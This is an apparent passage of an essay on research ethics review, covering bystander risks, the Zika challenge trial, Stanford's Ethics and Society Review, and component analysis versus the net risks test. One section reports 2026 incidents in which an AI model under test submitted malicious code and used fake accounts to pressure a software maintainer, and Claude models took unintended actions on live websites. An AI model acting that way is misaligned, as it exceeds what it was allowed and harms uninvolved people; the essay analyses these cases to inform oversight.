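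The other main reason is that boards would do the job badly. In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Hausman distinguishes process-related risks, which arise from carrying out a study, from outcome-related risks, which arise from its findings. He thinks boards should not consider outcome-related risks at all. A board belongs to one institution, does not represent the many groups that a discovery may help or hurt, and cannot coordinate its decisions with those of other boards. It already has to balance the importance of knowledge against risks to subjects, and he doubts that anyone knows exactly what that means.

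An obvious objection is that the clause lets the good effects of applying knowledge count as a benefit but doesn't let the bad effects count as a risk. The knowledge from a cancer drug trial, for example, is important because doctors will use it to treat future patients. Hausman accepts that the rule treats knowledge as if it were always good, but doubts that its drafters believed this, since people might be better off if scientists had never learned to make nuclear weapons. He defends the rule as a division of labor that keeps the board's task manageable. That defense depends on someone else considering the harms the board leaves out. The FDA decides whether companies may sell a new drug, but no one makes a similar decision about many other discoveries.

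Elisa Hurley, who directed PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, applied the objection to AI in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). The people whose data go into an AI system face a fairly low risk, mainly that someone will identify them. The most serious risk falls on the people the finished system makes decisions about. Her example is an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its designers used past spending on a patient to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their need. A board reviewing the algorithm's development could have considered the risk of a leak of medical records, but on Hurley's reading of the rules, it was supposed to ignore the risk of worse care for Black patients.

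Critics often contrast the clause with the Belmont Report, which also counts risks to subjects' families and to society. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the National Commission, which wrote the report, made investigators and their institutions responsible for the risks of particular projects and gave "members of the larger society" the duty to recognize the longer-term risks of new knowledge. Someone could defend the clause as carrying out that division, but nothing in the report supports ignoring the risk that a study will make a subject's wife ill.

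### Bystanders

She is left out of the assessment because she is a bystander, someone the research puts at risk who is not one of its subjects. The clause does not exclude her, because her illness comes from the conduct of the study, not from applying the knowledge it produces.

Research can harm people outside the study in many ways. Daniel Nelson, a former research-ethics official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave examples at a workshop recorded in the *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). In one, a university wanted to supply some dormitory showers and toilets with recycled wastewater. The residents would consent and learn not to drink it, but their visitors might not know to avoid it. In another, a professor studying how managers respond to complaints wrote to 200 restaurants, falsely claiming that a diner had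 caught severe food poisoning. Kitchen staff could have lost their jobs as a result.

The US rules mention non-subjects in only two places, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a statement by SACHRP, the committee that advises the HHS secretary on research subjects. Institutions must report unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", and a separate set of rules limits the risk to a fetus when a pregnant woman takes part. So a board may hear about an injured bystander afterwards, although no general rule required it to consider her beforehand. US rules also set no specific limit on the risk to nonparticipants and do not require their consent, according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* In *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, Eyal, Kimmelman and colleagues (2019) found that some other guidelines hardly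 consider bystanders, while others protect them more than participants.

The omission is odd given the history. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers watched syphilis run its course in Black men without treating them. From 1975 the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, came to the problem through gene therapy, in which doctors often deliver the new gene in a modified virus that the patient may shed and pass on. OHRP reports that he defines bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people or groups, other than the subjects, as a direct consequence of the research activities. He expressly excludes harm from the knowledge gained and its application, so his proposal would not change the long-range effects clause. He argues that all three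 Belmont principles extend to bystanders, who are exposed involuntarily, and that patients will stop trusting medical evidence if researchers are careless with the public. He wants boards to ask whether there is a bystander risk and whether another body is already managing it. If none is, the board should examine the researchers' plan and have it changed, or if necessary stop the study.

Hausman agrees that bystanders deserve protection but thinks review boards should not provide it. He tests his view on a hard case from the University of Wisconsin, where doctors wanted to keep a dying patient alive with a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease to humans. The board limited its review to the patient's risks only after it learned that others had been alerted to the danger.

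Hausman concedes that somebody had to consider that danger, and that the board was well placed to notice it. But he gives four reasons against making it the board's job:

1. Protecting bystanders requires general policies about acceptable risk, which boards have no authority to make.
2. Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can also endanger bystanders, and boards do not review it.
3. Protecting bystanders may conflict with protecting subjects.
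4. Subjects usually consent and may benefit, whereas bystanders often do neither, so a board that handled both would probably apply the wrong standard to one of them.

The second reason is the strongest, because the danger to a neighbor does not depend on whether the laboratory next door has human subjects. The third and fourth are problems for anyone who protects bystanders, and a board could adopt separate standards for the two groups. At the 2021 workshop, Hausman still thought boards would handle the task badly, but he asked what other institution could do it.

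SACHRP replied that many boards already consider risks to bystanders and should continue to, but only when those risks are more than minimal. Boards should rely on specialist bodies, such as radiation safety committees, where these exist. They should also consider "causal proximity", meaning how directly the research causes the harm. If a subject infects a relative, the infection is proximate, but if the relative's doctor then tries an unapproved treatment that causes a rare toxic reaction, the reaction is remote.

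SACHRP also counts some harm from publishing results. A study of aggression in the brothers of juvenile offenders might stigmatize such families directly, and the researchers could reduce this harm through careful design and wording. But if the results led the authorities to put those families under surveillance, that would be a long-range effect, which the board would not consider. This distinction limits the board's work, but it can exclude harms that are serious and common. In one of SACHRP's examples, half the subjects will take a long time to recover from an operation, so their families lose income or neglect other duties. SACHRP would leave out these effects because they depend on each family's circumstances.

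*Looking Beyond the IRB* is closer to Hausman's view. It accepts that researchers have a duty to prevent harm to groups, but looks for ways to do so during the research instead of giving more work to overburdened boards.

### The Zika trial

The need for another reviewer became pressing in 2016, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered a human challenge trial of Zika, in which researchers would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up work on a vaccine. An expert panel under the bioethicist Seema Shah concluded that consent and precautions, including confinement, could justify the known risks to the volunteers. The panel was more worried about bystanders, because nobody knew how long a volunteer could pass on the virus, which can spread through sex and mosquito bites and can damage a fetus. It thought the risk to others should be near zero, and the researchers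 could not promise that.

It also doubted that the trial would be useful, because the vaccine developers did not plan to wait for its results. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the panel held that such a trial might be justifiable in principle, but not at that time. The doubt about usefulness did not last. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* recounts that within a year, Zika outbreaks had become so few and unpredictable that an ordinary field trial of a vaccine would have been extremely difficult.

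Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues drew on this experience in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) to propose a new kind of review. Shah complained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. Research funders would look for studies with contentious risks and uncertain social value that put bystanders at substantial risk when they cannot protect themselves. A small group from a national pool of scientists, ethicists, clinicians and patient representatives would then judge each study and publish its opinion. This avoids Hausman's worry about local boards making national policy, but it would not cover a company that pays for its own research.

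Holly Fernandez Lynch, a panel member and co-author of the 2018 article, later criticized the panel's near-zero standard. She pointed out that it gave bystanders more protection than subjects enrolled under a waiver of consent, who may face minimal risk. At the 2021 workshop she argued that bystanders need no more protection than those subjects. She also noted that negligence law lets people impose reasonable risks on strangers, as drivers do, so how much protection bystanders need depends partly on whether research risks are special. Shah thought an unusual risk needs more caution than a familiar one because people do not know how to guard against it. That seems right for Zika in a city where nobody expects it, and it would apply even more to research on pathogens that could start a pandemic.

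### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A group of Stanford faculty and staff created the Ethics and Society Review to consider harms that review boards ignore. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Stanford's review board regards most AI projects as studies of an algorithm rather than of people, so it does not review them. The new panel considers risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. A Stanford institute that funds AI research enforces the review by withholding each grant until the project has completed it.

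Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, describing the project's main risks to society and the design decisions that will reduce them. The institute first chooses projects on scientific merit. At least two faculty members then read each one, including one from the project's field and one from a different background, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying projects. It passes some and asks researchers to respond to its concerns about others. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

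In early statements, researchers tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began requiring them to explain what they would do about it. This makes the process different from a board's weighing of risks against benefits. The panel considers benefits, but it mostly tries to improve projects the institute already wants to fund.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and the rest for smaller ones. It sent back 16, including all six for large grants, and eventually supported every proposal. For example, after the panel asked whether one team's AI tutors would replace teachers, the team promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress at work with sensors, which employers or repressive governments could use for surveillance. The team's first response dealt mainly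 with protecting data. The panel approved the project after the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from using a similar sensor without those features.

Of the 35 lead researchers on the smaller grants, 23 answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, and many wanted more guidance on what to look for. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review. The survey could not show whether the changes prevented any harm. Since every project passed, the first year did not test whether the panel would reject a dangerous project that the institute wanted to fund.

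The design depends on researchers needing the money. A frontier AI company funds itself, so an outside panel would need another source of power over it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require review before granting other resources, such as new staff. Computing time might work better for frontier AI, since nobody can train a large model without it. But a company that controlled its own computing time could waive the requirement.

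### Harm from testing a model and harm from releasing it

Hausman's distinction between process and outcome separates two kinds of AI harm. If a model under test breaks into a stranger's computer, the harm comes from the research process, and the long-range effects clause does not exclude it. If a criminal uses the model after release to break into the same computer, he is applying what the research produced, and the clause probably excludes the harm.

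"Probably" is necessary because the wording fits AI poorly. A model is more a product than a piece of knowledge, and harm on the day of its release is hardly long-range, so a board could read the clause as covering only what people do with published findings. Even then, the board would probably leave out the criminal's victim, because the victim is not a research subject. SACHRP's advice would not help much either, because the harm depends on the criminal's decision and so is causally remote, even if such crimes are common.

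The table supposes that the Common Rule applied to AI companies.

| Harm | Source of the harm | Does the clause exclude it? | Must a board weigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer in a chatbot study becomes depressed | Conduct of the study | No | Yes, she is a subject |
| A company releases a preview to study how users react, and it gives one of them dangerous advice | Conduct of the study | No | Yes, if the company collects information about that user |
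| A model under test damages a stranger's website | Conduct of the test | No | No, the stranger is a bystander |
| A criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital | Use of the finished model | Probably | No |

Whether the clause excludes a risk does not depend on how serious the harm would be. Suppose a model escaped from its developer's control during a test and shut down a hospital's computers. The clause would not stop a reviewer from counting that risk. If a user got the same model to do the same thing a month after release, the clause probably would stop the reviewer from counting it, although the patients would be just as badly off. The clause is therefore a large obstacle for someone who mainly fears misuse, but a smaller one than critics suggest for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI during development.

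### Two incidents in 2026

Testing has already affected people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave an Anthropic model live internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. The same month Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, with what it called minimal impact.

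The maintainer fits Kimmelman's definition of a bystander well, as an identifiable person who was not a subject. The model's fake accounts communicated with the maintainer, but the testers were studying the model. People who used the software were also at risk, since they might have installed the malicious code if the project had accepted it. It does not matter that nothing happened to them, because the definition concerns the prospect of harm.

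One could object that the harm would not have been a direct consequence of the research, because the model did something its testers had not intended. At the 2021 workshop, Fernandez Lynch considered the similar problem of volunteers exercising their right to leave a challenge trial while still infectious. She held that researchers must anticipate this and plan for it. The testers' responsibility seems at least as great, because they chose to connect the model to the internet and ran it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. How much they could have foreseen is less clear. SACHRP does not consider a risk foreseeable if it has never occurred before and researchers cannot ordinarily predict it. Anyone who runs such a test after the October reports can foresee the risk, whether or not the testers could have in July.

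Anthropic's cases are more mixed. Website operators whom Claude affected during an evaluation were bystanders of research, like the maintainer. Those it affected during internal use may not have been, because an employee who gives Claude an ordinary task is not investigating anything. The operators could have suffered the same harm either way, and probably would not have cared whether it came from research.

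A reviewer of either organization's tests would have started with minimizing risk and asked whether the model needed the live internet or could use a copy of a few websites. Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations after finding the problem. But even if the Common Rule had applied, no board would have asked beforehand whether live access was needed, because boards don't review model tests without human subjects. SACHRP's advice would not have changed this, since it concerns bystanders of studies that boards already review. The incidents therefore support Hausman's view that whoever protects bystanders should also cover research without human subjects.

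## Weighing risks against benefits in a clinical trial

A review board has to compare the risks and expected benefits of each procedure in a trial, because a trial that is worthwhile overall may include a procedure that isn't. Suppose cancer patients will receive a promising drug and also undergo a liver biopsy that only the researchers need. The drug may make joining worthwhile even if the biopsy is dangerous and almost useless. But *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the researchers could give the patients the drug without the biopsy. The biopsy therefore needs its own justification. In an NIH lecture, *Risk-Benefit Assessment in Clinical Research*, Wendler calls it the "fallacy of the package deal" to let the drug's benefits excuse the biopsy's risks.

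The regulations give boards no method for avoiding this mistake. In 2001 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission found that boards had "no clear criteria" for deciding whether risks are reasonable. It recommended component analysis, a method the Canadian bioethicist Charles Weijer developed with Paul Miller. David Wendler and Franklin Miller of the NIH later proposed a rival method, the net risks test. Under both methods, the board judges each procedure separately, but the methods differ on whether a trial may give patients a treatment slightly worse than the one they would otherwise get.

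### Component analysis

Weijer summarizes the method in *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* (2004). A board first sorts the trial's procedures into two groups. Therapeutic procedures, such as a drug or a way of setting a ventilator, are those that may benefit the participant, according to the evidence. Nontherapeutic procedures, such as extra blood samples and the liver biopsy, only help to answer the study's question.

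Therapeutic procedures must satisfy clinical equipoise, a condition that Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987. Equipoise exists when expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a firm opinion. In 1747, for example, the ship's surgeon James Lind tested six treatments for scurvy, each on a pair of sailors. He felt sure that one of them, sea water, was a bad treatment, but he still gave it to two of the men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lind's view did not rule out the trial because experts at the time had not agreed on a treatment.

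Nontherapeutic procedures are not expected to benefit the participant, so Weijer thinks it makes no sense to weigh their risks against such a benefit. The board instead asks whether the study needs the procedure, whether researchers could combine it with routine care, and whether the knowledge is worth the risk that remains. If the participants cannot consent, Weijer also limits the risk to a minor increase over minimal risk. A trial is acceptable only if both its therapeutic and its nontherapeutic procedures pass.

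Weijer wrote the article to defend research in intensive care. US regulators had investigated three trials of treatments for severe lung failure, and one had to stop enrolling patients during the review. He argued that such patients are in grave danger whether or not they join a trial. Under equipoise, the trial's treatments are roughly as good as ordinary care, so the only added risk comes from a few blood tests and copying data. He concluded that many of these trials pose only minimal risk.

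That conclusion goes too far. Equipoise means that experts cannot agree which treatment is safer, but one of the two may still kill more patients. If it does, some people will die because the trial assigned them to it, even though the risk to their lives may have been fair when they entered.

Critics also point out that experts may disagree about the best treatment for patients in general even when the right choice for a particular patient is clear. For example, someone with a damaged liver may do badly on a drug that the liver has to break down. Defenders accept this, and *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* describes equipoise as necessary but not sufficient. The doctor must also use clinical judgment about each patient before offering them a place in the trial.

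Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe raise a more serious objection in *Limits to research risks* (2009). They ask why well-informed patients should not be allowed to accept a modestly worse treatment for the sake of important results. Under component analysis, the same patients may already accept a biopsy that can only harm them. If they may take a one-in-a-thousand risk from a biopsy, it is hard to see why they may not take the same risk from a drug.

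The usual reply is that patients join a trial to get treatment, and a doctor has a duty not to give them worse treatment in order to learn something. But a doctor who puts the patient's medical interests first would not perform the research biopsy either. A better reply is that many participants do not understand that chance will decide which drug they get. A patient who believes that the doctor has picked the best drug for her has not agreed to take a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several studies that found this misunderstanding, which often persists after attempts to correct it.

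### The net risks test

Wendler and Franklin Miller's test does not sort procedures into the two groups. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes its steps. The board first has the researchers minimize the risks of every procedure. It then asks whether each procedure's possible clinical benefit to the participant makes up for its risks and burdens. If so, the procedure is acceptable. If not, the excess is a net risk, and the board must decide whether it is low enough and whether the procedure's social value justifies it. Finally, the board adds up the net risks of all the procedures and checks that the total is not excessive.

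A net risk can arise in three ways. It is absolute if a procedure's benefits do not justify its risks, as with a blood sample taken only for laboratory research. It is relative if the procedure is worth having but a better alternative is available. It is indirect if the procedure makes something else worse, for example when an experimental cancer drug weakens another drug the patient is taking. In ordinary medicine any net risk is a reason not to go ahead, according to *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, but in research a small one may be acceptable.

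Wendler suggests deciding whether the benefits make up for the risks by asking whether an informed clinician would recommend the procedure to the participant. The answer depends on the participant's other treatment options. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 early trials of cancer drugs in 4,604 children. About 10% of the children responded to the drug, and about 2% died of its effects. The response rate was 28% for blood cancers and 3% for solid tumors. A clinician might recommend such a trial to a child with leukemia who has run out of other treatments, but would not recommend it to a child whom an existing drug would probably cure.

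Defenders of component analysis objected that the test does not define "low enough" and does not explain how doctors could offer their own patients a trial that was bad for them. The complaint about vagueness applies to component analysis too, since a board that uses it must judge whether a biopsy's risks are "reasonable" in relation to the knowledge to be gained. The two sides do disagree about the duties of doctors. Franklin Miller and others hold that research has its own ethics, because its purpose is to help future patients, and that a researcher who tells participants this plainly is not betraying them.

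### One trial under both methods

The following trial and all its figures are invented. Researchers want to compare a new drug for ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, with the standard drug. They will enroll 1,000 adults and assign half to each drug. Every participant will also have one bowel biopsy solely for research. The biopsy causes serious bleeding in 1 person in 1,000.

In a year, the standard drug gives 1 patient in 100 a serious infection, and 10 in 100 have a flare-up that puts them in the hospital. The new drug causes 3 serious infections per 100 patients, but it may prevent some flare-ups. Optimistic experts expect 6 flare-ups per 100 patients on the new drug, and pessimistic ones expect 10. If an infection and a flare-up are about equally bad, they can be added together, which gives 11 serious complications per 100 patients on the standard drug and between 9 and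 13 on the new one.

Under component analysis, the treatments pass because the experts disagree about which is better. The biopsy passes if the study needs it, if researchers cannot take the tissue during an examination the patient is having anyway, and if the knowledge is worth about one case of serious bleeding. The net risks test gives nearly the same result. At the middle of the experts' range, 11 in 100 patients on the new drug would also have a complication, so the drug poses no net risk. The biopsy's net risk is 0.1 percentage points, which the board compares with the trial's social value.

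Now suppose the researchers replace the new drug with an old one that costs a twentieth as much. Experts agree that the old drug is slightly worse, with the same rate of infection but 12 flare-ups per 100 patients instead of 10. They do not know the exact difference, which a health service needs to know to decide whether the expensive drug is worth the money.

| | New drug against standard drug | Cheap old drug against standard drug |
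|---|---|---|
| Serious complications per 100 patients a year | 9 to 13, against 11 | 13, against 11 |
| Component analysis of the treatments | Pass, because experts disagree | Fail, because experts agree |
| Net risk from the treatments | None, at the middle estimate | 2 percentage points for half the participants |
| Expected extra complications, including the biopsy | 1 | 11 |
| Verdict of component analysis | Approve if the knowledge justifies the biopsy | Reject |
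| Verdict of the net risks test | Approve if the knowledge justifies the biopsy | Approve if the knowledge justifies 11 complications |

Under component analysis, the board has to reject the second trial, however useful the answer would be. Under the net risks test, it has to weigh the value of the answer against 10 extra flare-ups among the 500 people on the cheap drug and one case of bleeding among all 1,000. If patients recover fully from a flare-up and the savings could pay for treating thousands of others, a board might approve the trial. If flare-ups often led surgeons to remove part of the bowel, it should refuse. Between those cases, two careful boards could easily disagree, as boards often do about the same protocol.

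Experts may disagree about which drug a health service should buy once they consider price, and a defender of equipoise could cite that disagreement to justify the trial. But a patient who already receives the better drug gains nothing when the health service saves money.

The second verdict also depends on where the trial takes place. If patients in a poor country would otherwise get no drug at all, both groups are better off in the trial, and the net risk from the treatments disappears. Wendler accepts that a trial may be risky in one place and potentially beneficial in another. The comparison is correct but incomplete. It makes trials easiest to approve where ordinary care is worst, so a board needs some other reason to stop a sponsor from taking advantage of that.

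The net risks test handles the cheap drug better, because it takes the size of the harm into account. Equipoise is the safer rule when participants cannot make the trade for themselves or probably do not understand it. SACHRP recommended component analysis for studies in children, according to Relias Media's *Weigh risks/benefits under component analysis model*. Westra and de Beaufort (2011), in *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment*, think boards would find more of the net risks in a protocol if they used the two methods together.

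### London's approach and the Rid and Wendler framework

Neither method settles how much net risk is too much. In 2006, the philosopher Alex John London tried to answer this with what he called the integrative approach, based on equal regard for the basic interests of participants and of the people the research is meant to help. He argued that the total uncompensated risk to a participant's basic interests should not exceed the risk that society allows in activities with a similar structure. These activities must aim to help others, be under public oversight, and involve one person acting on behalf of another. Firefighters and paramedics were among his examples of people who take risks to help others.

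Miller and Joffe doubt that the comparison supports so strong a conclusion. Society may be wrong to tolerate a dangerous activity, so the fact that it allows a risk to firefighters does not show that the risk is justified. They also question whether researchers act on behalf of participants as a lawyer acts for a client. And a firefighter uses skill to stay safe, whereas a research participant mostly has to submit to what the researchers do.

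London's defenders can answer that the comparison at least exposes inconsistency. A society that praises paramedics for taking a certain risk, but forbids volunteers to take the same risk in a vaccine trial, should be able to explain the difference. Miller and Joffe accept a modest version of this argument. They think the comparison helps identify which features matter, and may suggest a limit on research risk when people are confident about the risks of the other activity.

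Rid and Wendler (2011), in *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, were more concerned that boards worked unsystematically. They expanded the net risks test into seven steps:

1. Make sure that the study has social value and sound methods, and increase its value if possible.
2. Identify the individual procedures.
3. Evaluate and reduce the risks to participants.
4. Evaluate and enhance the potential benefits to participants.
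5. Decide whether any procedure poses a net risk.
6. Decide whether the potential benefits of other procedures justify that net risk.
7. Decide whether the study's social value justifies any net risk that remains.

Assessing social value first saves work, because a study that can't produce any knowledge can't justify even a small risk. The sixth step is more surprising, because it lets the benefits of one procedure count towards the risks of another. A board that applied this step loosely would again be judging the study's risks and benefits as a package.

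Bernabe and colleagues object that both the framework and component analysis mix up four tasks: describing the risks and benefits, judging how much they matter, changing the study to improve them, and making the decision. In the seven steps, for example, the committee begins improving the study before anyone has described its risks. They think the sponsor should describe the risks and benefits, because it has the experts, and the committee should then judge that description and make the decision.

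Bernabe and colleagues suggest using methods from decision theory to make the judging explicit. In one method, reviewers score each option on several factors, multiply each score by a weight for the factor's importance, and add up the results. Their example compares a psychiatric study drug with the standard drug on six factors. With their scores and weights, the standard drug gets 296 points and the study drug 276. The factor for whether a drug triggers further psychological problems has the highest possible weight, 1. If a reviewer lowered that weight to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the study drug would score higher, by 252 to 248.

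Rid and Wendler distrust such calculations because they produce a single verdict for each protocol. Bernabe and colleagues reply that the numbers are meant to show reviewers where they disagree. The example supports this reply, because two members who reached opposite conclusions could find out that they differed about one weight. It also supports Rid and Wendler, because the calculation doesn't show which weight is right. The objection about order is weaker now, because in Wendler's more recent version of the framework, boards "identify" the risks before they minimize them.

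### Which benefits count

A board may count direct benefit, which participants may get from the procedure under study, and the value of the knowledge to other people. *Social value* defines the second as the value that an intervention could eventually have for the well-being of patients or society. Wendler reports that most commentators think boards should leave out payment and the indirect benefits of taking part, such as a free check-up unrelated to the drug being tested. Yet boards are supposed to count every kind of risk, including financial risk.

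Not counting payment as a benefit prevents sponsors from buying approval, though it looks unfair to participants who value the money. Suppose a board rejects a study because the drug is too dangerous for healthy volunteers at a fee of $1,000. If payment counted as a benefit, the sponsor could offer $50,000 or add free dental care and ask again, although the drug would be exactly as dangerous. The people most likely to accept would be those who most needed the money.

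Some philosophers think research does not deserve this special treatment. Factory workers also take risks for the benefit of others, and most people think consent and a fair wage make this acceptable. The comparison is a reasonable argument for paying volunteers well. It is a weaker argument that a review board should count pay as offsetting risk, because governments do not normally let a factory remove the guards from its machines in exchange for raising wages.

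Direct benefit can also be too unlikely to count. A research biopsy occasionally reveals a treatable disease, but too rarely to justify the biopsy, or doctors would already do it as part of ordinary care. A patient who enters a placebo-controlled trial with an even chance of receiving the drug has some prospect of benefit, but the placebo itself offers her none. If she has to give up an effective treatment to take part, a board that follows the net risks test should count the loss of that treatment as a relative net risk.

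The value of knowledge is the hardest part to estimate. A vaccine trial may be worth far more if the vaccine proves effective than if it fails. Even a clear result helps only if people act on it. The Royal Navy did not give its sailors citrus fruit until about fifty years after Lind's scurvy experiment. The estimate is even harder when nobody knows the probabilities of harm or benefit, as with a frontier AI release.

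### Upper limits on risk

*Risk and Risk-Benefit Evaluations in Biomedical Research* (Rid, 2012) lists the upper limit on risk among the basic unsolved problems. US regulations set no such limit for adults who consent. They do set limits for children, though a government official can approve an exception after an expert panel reviews the study.

The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code is the best-known attempt to set a limit on research risk. It forbids an experiment if there is reason to believe beforehand that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps," when the experimenting physicians are also subjects. Miller and Joffe point out that the code does not specify how likely death must be, or whether more valuable knowledge would permit more risk. Taken literally, the rule also makes the limit depend on the size of the study. If each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying,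 a study of 20 people will probably have no deaths, but a study of 5,000 will almost certainly have at least one.

The drafters added the exception with Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in mind. Around 1900, Reed's team in Cuba exposed volunteers to mosquitoes it suspected of carrying the disease, and injected some of the volunteers with blood from patients. Estimates of the death rate from yellow fever ran from 10% to 60%, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one of the investigators who had experimented on themselves died. An experimenter who shares the danger shows that he is sincere and has a strong reason to be careful. But sharing the danger does not make the experiment safer for the others, and he may care about the result far more than they do.

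Miller and Joffe argue against any limit on risk fixed in advance, though they are sometimes cited in favor of one. They can find no principle that would make a given probability of death too high regardless of what the study might achieve. In an epidemic of avian influenza, infecting volunteers might speed up a vaccine that saved millions of lives. A ceiling that suited ordinary research could forbid this even if the volunteers understood the danger and wanted to help.

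Miller and Joffe nevertheless urge caution, and compare research with organ donation. Surgeons remove kidneys and parts of lungs and livers from healthy donors, of whom between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 die from the operation. Miller and Joffe ask whether a volunteer could give a kidney to a laboratory that would use it to study organ preservation and then throw it away. Most people would hesitate, although the operation is just as dangerous in both cases. The difference is that a transplant is very likely to help a particular patient, while one experiment usually adds only a little to knowledge that may or may not lead to better treatment. Deaths in research also damage public trust, and Miller and Joffe mention those of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial and Ellen Roche in a study of asthma.

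According to Wendler, those who want strict limits on research risks argue that judgments of social benefit are unreliable, that the researchers themselves cause the harm, and that participants may not understand what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reason that would apply even if consent were perfect. It describes a hypothetical study in which researchers physically and emotionally abuse willing adults for a week to test treatments for victims of abuse. Almost everyone in research ethics would forbid this study, because there are things researchers should not do to people even if they agree.

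The abuse example supports a ban on certain kinds of treatment more than a limit on the probability of death. The unreliability of boards is a better argument for such a limit. Miller and Joffe are probably right that any exact number would be arbitrary, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still make drivers safer. If boards tend to overrate the importance of the studies they review, a rough limit would prevent some bad approvals. It would need an exception for emergencies, perhaps with national review, because otherwise it would block the research for which high risk is easiest to justify.

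### How dangerous trials have been

Most studies with healthy volunteers fall far below such a limit. Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a new drug in people, and when the participants are healthy, all of the risk is net risk. In *The BMJ* in 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues pooled 394 of these trials, none of which tested cancer drugs. The trials took place between 2004 and 2011 and had 11,028 paid volunteers, some of whom joined more than one trial. According to Pharmacy Times' *Early-Stage Drug Trials Deemed Safe for Healthy Patients*, 63.7% of the volunteers had at least one adverse event, but fewer than 1% had a serious one. Half the serious events were unrelated to the drugs or the study procedures. Penn Today mentions a case of dengue fever and events in people taking a placebo.

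These figures are good evidence about the typical trial but weak evidence about rare disasters. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials each year. A disaster that struck one volunteer in 50,000 would happen about twice a year, yet a sample of 11,028 would most likely miss it. In a British trial that Miller and Joffe mention, several healthy volunteers had drastic immune reactions to a drug that nobody had expected to be so dangerous. Boards also review one study at a time, but some volunteers join several in a row. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* reports that little is known about the cumulative risk to them.

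Human challenge trials, like the one proposed for Zika, also have a fairly good safety record, though they sound more alarming. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* covers 308 studies from 1980 to 2021, with 15,046 participants. In the 187 studies that reported on serious adverse events, 0.2% of participants had at least one that was caused by the infection. Severe symptoms were more common, at 5.6% to 15.8% in the studies that graded them. The other 121 studies did not report on serious events, though they may have been just as safe. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 29 serious events among roughly 3,000 infected or exposed volunteers, or about 1 per 100. That count may include events that the infection did not cause.

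Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed testing vaccines by deliberately infecting healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading. Their age would keep the danger low, and some would have caught the virus anyway. If a volunteer had a 40% chance of catching it at home, deliberate infection would add only 60 percentage points to that chance. Reed's volunteers in Cuba had also lived with the disease they risked. As with the cheap drug, this reasoning makes people in the worst situation look like the most suitable subjects. A board should at least ask whether the researchers could reduce the background danger instead.

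Imperial College London ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial in 2021. It recruited 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 and screened them for known risk factors. The researchers put the virus in their noses, quarantined them for at least 14 days and followed them for about a year, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. Six received an antiviral drug as a precaution. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the 34 people in the main analysis developed a sustained infection. Most of the 18 had mild symptoms, and nobody became seriously unwell.

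With only 18 infections, that result could not have shown the trial was safe. Even if the true risk of serious illness had been 15%, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no serious cases. What doctors already knew about Covid-19 in healthy young adults was better evidence, and the board had it before the trial began.

The benefits had changed more than the risks by then. The 2020 proposal justified infecting people on the grounds that an earlier vaccine would save lives, but the first volunteers entered the Imperial trial in March 2021, when Britain was already vaccinating its population. The trial's purpose was to study the course of infection and develop a method for testing later vaccines and drugs. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* calls it the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic. The trial's findings were still useful, but a board that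 had approved it for the reasons given in 2020 would have needed to weigh its risks and benefits again.

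## Exposing people who have not consented

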